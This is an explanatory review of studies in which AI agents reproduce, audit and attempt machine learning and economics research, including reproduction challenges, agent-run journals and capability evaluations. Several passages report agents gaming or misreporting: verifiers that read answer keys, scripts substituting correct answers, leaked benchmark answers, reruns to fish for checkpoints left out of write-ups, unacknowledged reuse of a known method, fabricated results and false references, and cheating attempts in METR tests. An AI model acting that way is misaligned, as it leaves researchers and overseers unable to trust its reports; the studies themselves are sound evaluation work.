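One claim was a mathematical statement about a parameter α, for values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested α = 2/3 in networks of 60 different widths and found that the statement failed. Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths and found that it held. The statement had also appeared to fail at 0.66, but this second agent attributed that to slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions because each fitted the evidence in its own logbook.

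If the calculation at 2/3 is right, the claim is false, no matter how many agents confirm it at other values. A majority vote among logbooks would therefore be a bad way to settle such conflicts, since most agents will probably test the easy cases.

Another agent had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations falsified. A falsification from this challenge is a reason to look again at a paper, but not enough to reject its claim.

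The organisers relied on people for the final checks. Hugging Face's team reviewed the logbooks of potential prizewinners, according to its page *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), and Abid reports that some claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong on review. Reviewers also need to know what else an agent tried, because a logbook can leave out runs that didn't fit its conclusions. The full record of the agent's session would help, but the rules required it only for two special prizes. More generally, 83% of research-agent systems release their code but only 38% release seeds and session records, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

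### Errors in the original papers

The most useful product of the challenge may be the errors that people confirmed, because these don't depend on how the judge counted. Abid lists four:

- A theorem about robustness was flawed.
- Some counterexamples appeared only after a long time, so short experiments had missed them.
- The loss function in a paper's theory differed from the one in its code.
- Padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length, had distorted an evaluation.

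The organisers contacted authors, who confirmed several of the findings and began corrections. Agents could probably find more errors like the second one in scientific machine learning, where a learned simulator can look stable for hundreds of steps and then drift from the true solution.

Conference papers have no obvious place for such corrections. *Position* (2025) calls on machine learning conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques, partly because other researchers waste time building on flawed work. The proposal is more urgent now that campaigns like this one can produce hundreds of disputed claims in three weeks.

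SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, studied the same conference in more depth. Its agents audited all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of them, and more than 80% in only eight. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) gives the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share above 80% is therefore 8% or 9%, depending on which total is used.

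Many of the failures came from missing files, broken software or incomplete instructions. Four papers depended on models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Other problems were errors in the papers or their releases. The main advantage claimed in one paper was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. An agent can find that kind of mistake by counting parameters, without training anything.

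In SAI's audit, the median cost of reproducing a whole paper was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost over $100,000 each. Oral papers may need more compute than most, but $20 would cover only a tiny fraction of these costs. RECLAIM avoids them by testing only one inexpensive result per paper.

### Economics, where authors have to release their code

Many economics journals require authors to publish a replication package, which contains the code and usually the data behind an article. Missing materials therefore rule out fewer papers in a campaign to reproduce economics research.

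*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied one workflow to 4,452 packages from five leading journals. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) The workflow reruns the calculations, compares them with the published numbers and tests how sensitive the results are. It then looks for faster or more accurate ways to do the same calculations, and for ways to extend the analysis.

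The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). In 496 articles (11%), it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. Some of these gains came from standard programming practice, such as compiling the code or processing a whole column of data at once. Others came from known mathematics, such as replacing an approximation with an exact formula. In 923 articles, the workflow developed an extension that fitted the original aims and assumptions.

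The speed gains are easier to trust than the discrepancies or the extensions because anyone can run the two programs and compare their times and outputs. The speed gains also resemble the typical gains in AGENT4SCI, where agents mostly applied well-known techniques.

Even with a package, whether a result can be reproduced depends partly on which data the work starts from. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 human teams checked 64 recent articles from one psychology journal. Of these articles, 58.2% were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The hard part was repeating the cleaning and exclusions that came before the analysis. Preprocessing is a weak point in scientific machine learning papers too.

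### What a flagged discrepancy means

In the economics study, a discrepancy is a difference between a published finding and the workflow's result. The published number could be wrong, but the package could also differ slightly from the version the authors used, the software could have changed, or the workflow could have misread a table. Schwartz and colleagues say they don't aim to evaluate the articles, and they are still improving the workflow and extending its coverage of the appendices.

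The 78% is also a count of articles with at least one discrepancy, and a long article offers many chances for one. Suppose an article and its appendix contain 200 numbers, and each has a 0.75% chance of differing for some trivial reason. The chance of at least one difference is

1 − 0.9925²⁰⁰ = 0.78

So the rate could be 78% even if more than 99% of the numbers matched. The real causes are surely more varied, but we can't rule this out from the headline figure alone.

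In the sensitivity tests, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. This figure also needs careful interpretation, because an estimate close to zero can double or change sign after a very small absolute change, and the estimate may not be the article's main result.

程 describes a system based on GPT-5 that found at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI venues, with an average of 4.7 per paper. Because almost every paper has at least one flagged error, the presence of a flag can't separate good papers from bad ones. A more useful figure is that 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers had an error that might affect how readers interpret the results.

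Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had people check the accuracy of such flags in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They ran an auditing agent on 100 randomly chosen papers. After a second pass tried to refute each finding, 609 discrepancies remained in the 87 papers with code. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial.

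This false-alarm rate is impressively low. But most of the findings concerned missing code or differences between the paper's description and its code, which can be real without making the published result wrong. The check also doesn't show how many problems the agent missed.

To measure how well agents find problems in papers, evaluators need papers whose problems they already know. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes these problems from complaints that users posted on the code pages of 1,149 machine learning papers. Such complaints are easy to collect and describe real problems, but they are incomplete, so an agent may find a genuine fault that no user has reported.

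### Agents checking one another's studies

In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released a preprint on a community of AI agents that wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that, over twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, while 936 agents wrote the code and the papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the results are only indirectly relevant to scientific machine learning.

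The agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its ordinary referees read only the text of a submission. In a test with 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions, the referees caught the flaw in 11 drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. They were reacting to any mention of the weakness, including an honest disclosure of it.

Reading the code worked much better. When the referees ran out of credit, the agent acting as editor inspected the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Prompted by the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission and found leaked benchmark answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to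 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20%). These percentages don't exactly measure the referees' accuracy, because a criticism can be valid without overturning the conclusion. But the severity rating alone didn't reliably predict whether a conclusion would hold.

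The agents were worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Few new methods

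Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated both sets with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for how well their claims fitted the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty. The overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured replication process. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

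These ratings deserve little weight because the Gemini judges read only the text, and elsewhere in the study all 21 text-only judging setups failed a basic test with scrambled words.

A count of what the papers contributed is more informative. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of these studies with 166 human papers from major conferences:

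| | Agents' studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies instead diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and did not solve it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) probably bases its claim of "far fewer novel concepts" on this comparison, since the gap in the ratings was small.

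The comparison exaggerates the difference in ability. The human papers had all passed peer review at conferences that favour new methods, while the agents' community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. A fairer test would ask both groups for a new method and include the human papers that reviewers rejected. But the gap between 11% and 76% is large, and incentives may not explain all of it. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring others.

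## From reproducing results to doing research

The 936-agent community ran and criticised hundreds of experiments but produced few new methods. Even so, benchmark designers and AI companies often treat success at reproducing papers as a sign of progress towards automated research, and a reasonable argument supports this view.

An agent that rebuilds a paper has to understand a method, write and debug code, manage a computing budget and interpret the results, just as a researcher with a new idea does. A reproduction is much easier to grade than original research because it has a known answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

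Reproduction would matter even if it tested only engineering. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most still expected that solving the existing engineering tests would greatly speed up AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argues that this speedup has begun, because AI systems now do a major part of the work and help the people who do the rest work faster.

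The argument's weak point is that the known answer also helps the agent. The agent learns from the paper which method to use, which experiment to run and roughly what number to expect. Several 2026 studies removed some or all of this help, but they tested agents on AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about scientific machine learning.

### Matching a discovery the agents hadn't seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave agents a problem that people had recently solved. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and neither model had seen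 the SDPO paper.

Each method's score was the share of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline that it achieved. For example, if SDPO had raised a result from 50 to 60, a method that reached 51.5 would have scored 15%. Owen and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and that Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. A more generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but its method made training slower, and the gain shrank when Epoch compared results at similar training times. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than found a new one.

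Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch finished the study. They showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper, so for them the task was closer to reimplementing the method from memory. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper.

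Agents that knew the idea also fell short, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain the low scores. This supports part of the argument for reproduction tests, namely that an agent that can't get a known method to work will probably struggle to develop a new one.

These results don't show how agents compare with people, though. Epoch used one technique that was already known to work, and a human researcher with the same budget might also fail to find anything as good. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch tested that version, the limits could have lowered its score.

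### Unpublished questions, graded by people who had studied them

Kirgis and colleagues used questions whose answers nobody had published. They took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, gave it to an agent and asked original authors to grade the result. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect out-of-distribution inputs to a model for tabular data.

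The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for GPUs. It completed all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of eleven coauthors predicted the agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

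The graders gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agent's first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but problems began when those hypotheses failed.

The agent tried six approaches to the detection question and rejected all of them within 14 hours, after small or artificial tests. It had about 110 hours left but never went back to look for a better approach. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion one of the original authors called "a huge leap" from the evidence. When AI reviewers kept rejecting its drafts, it added caveats and narrowed its claims. It finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

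GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, made many of the same mistakes on this question. It did find a real dataset to test on, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best candidate.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agent had to submit a paper even if it had no answer, which may have pushed it towards a negative result. But the scores were so low, and the criticisms so specific, that blind reviewers would probably have rejected the papers too.

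### Complete papers with weak experiments

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent received a broad topic, such as computer vision or operating system design, then had to choose a question, run the experiments and write the paper. Three agents each covered 13 topics three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 apiece. The study dates from May 2026, and all three models now have stronger successors.

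An automatic reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. But this reviewer would have accepted 52% of the submissions that ICLR rejected. All three agents' scores fell when the reviewers could see the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference.

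They checked the papers against the agents' files and found three main failures: fabricated results, too few experiments and plans that the agent didn't carry out. They counted false references as a form of fabrication. The table shows the share of papers with each problem:

| Problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings didn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
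| Some references were false or wrong | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments for the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

GPT-5.4 in Codex was also one of the best combinations on CORE-Bench, solving up to 38 of 39 tasks. An agent can therefore be almost perfect at rerunning published code and still fail to produce a publishable paper. Reimplementation scores may be a better guide to research ability, because the agent has to build more of the experiment itself.

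Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute wasn't the bottleneck. They had Codex repeat the eight topics that need a GPU on faster H100 hardware, and its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. With 24 papers in each group, the drop could easily be due to chance, and they didn't repeat the test with the other agents. Still, Codex's most common failure was running too few experiments, which faster hardware should help with if the agent uses it. RECLAIM's agents and the OpenClaw runs also left resources unused.

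### Better experiments than the experts on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) got a much more favourable result by testing a narrower skill. It measured how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results. The tested model, called the Researcher, never writes experimental code. It describes each experiment to a Coder agent, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. This is nearly the reverse of a reimplementation, in which the paper specifies the experiment and the agent writes the code.

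The eight unpublished tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The Researcher has 40 hours of computing on one H100 and receives a validation score for each submission. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same tasks with the same Coder and budget, but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

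The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the lower of their two final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier would be 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which corresponds to matching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's typical run against the best of several human attempts.

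The models' advantage over the experts is more in efficiency than in final results. Among leading models, the efficiency multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months. Models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling real improvements from noise. Those experts measured the variation between runs at the start, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

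A language model also classified 540 of the models' official submissions by novelty and found none with a component new to the literature. Prime Intellect likewise found no fundamentally new method in separate experiments on training speed. But none of the human submissions to TasteVal had a new component either, so a short contest with a fixed score may not be a good place to look for new components.

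### Why the results point in different directions

Differences between the models used in these studies can't fully explain the results. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, with a wide interval that includes the experts' level of 1. A model can be close to expert level at choosing the next experiment and still do poorly on an open question.

One difference is that TasteVal provides a validation score, which quickly shows when an idea isn't working. The OpenClaw agent had to design its own tests and judge whether they were strong enough to reject an idea, and it judged this badly.

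Jaffe and Sherburn tested the value of feedback by hiding the score and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and no experts worked under the same conditions. But the drop is in the expected direction, and Opus 4.5's multiplier fell by a similar proportion.

The human baselines also differ, since TasteVal's experts had 40 GPU-hours while the unpublished papers came from months of work. An agent could beat experts working within that limit and still fall well short of their best long-term work.

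The table shows what the agent has to supply in each kind of test:

| Part of the work | Reproduction | Jaffe and Sherburn | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | No | No | No | No |
| Choosing the method | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing and running the code | Yes, except in reruns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding how to measure success | Rarely | No | No | Yes |
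| Judging whether the evidence is strong enough | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

A reproduction score therefore measures how well an agent reads a method, fills in missing details, builds the experiment and finds mistakes. It doesn't measure how well the agent judges whether a question is worth asking, what to do when the chosen method fails or when to abandon a project. In scientific machine learning, it also doesn't measure whether the agent can choose a fair baseline, because the agent normally reuses the paper's comparison. Improvement tasks such as AGENT4SCI let the agent choose the method too, but the score is still fixed, and most of the gains there came from engineering.

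Reproduction tests could cover more of these decisions by hiding them from the agent. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) uses 152 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR. Agents got background comparable to what the original researchers had, and they frequently failed to recover the key decisions. This is a useful test of judgement, but similarity to the original isn't the same as quality, because two good researchers could choose different methods for the same question.

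Most of these studies came before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. This suggests that high benchmark scores still overstate how well models do on ordinary professional work, though the study didn't test research directly.

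### Why laboratories and evaluators track this ability

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company will look for and how it will respond. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, all three frameworks treat automated AI research as a capability to track. If AI systems help to build their successors, progress could speed up and leave less time to find and fix problems. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that the process could become harder for people to understand or control, and that competition gives companies a reason to remove people from it.

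Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench partly as a measure for these frameworks, and OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included some PaperBench papers among the tests for AI self-improvement. But the frameworks' thresholds concern the effect on research as a whole. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the highest level, Critical, means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A PaperBench score can't be converted into that kind of speed-up.

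Published assessments of newer models also use other evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before its release (METR, 2026). The result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. R&D World reports one estimate that the model could complete tasks 71 hours long, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of its estimates robust, but concluded that the model fell short of the Critical level. FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's levels for both automating and accelerating machine learning research as not reached.

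A more direct approach is to measure how much faster people work with a given model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either would speed up a whole laboratory.

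Waiting to see whether AI progress accelerates provides evidence only after the new capabilities exist, as METR points out in a July 2026 note. Reproduction tests can give an earlier signal if people interpret them carefully. A high score shows that engineering is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but not that the agent can do research alone. A low score isn't strong evidence of safety, because a poorly matched harness can hide much of a model's ability, and an agent that is bad at following someone else's methods might still succeed with its own, as some did on NatureBench.

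The other reason to track reproduction is that people will need help checking what agents produce. Epoch's researchers couldn't rely on either agent's write-up without checking the results themselves. At $9 a paper, agents can produce research far faster than experts can review it. An agent that reliably reruns experiments and compares the code with the claims would help with this, even if it never produced an original idea.

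Such a checker would also make research agents easier to improve, because a reliable judge of research quality could supply the reward for training them, as Kirgis and colleagues note. The AI reviewers in their study rejected every draft from the review agent's rounds, but both final papers were poor, so we can't tell from the study whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.
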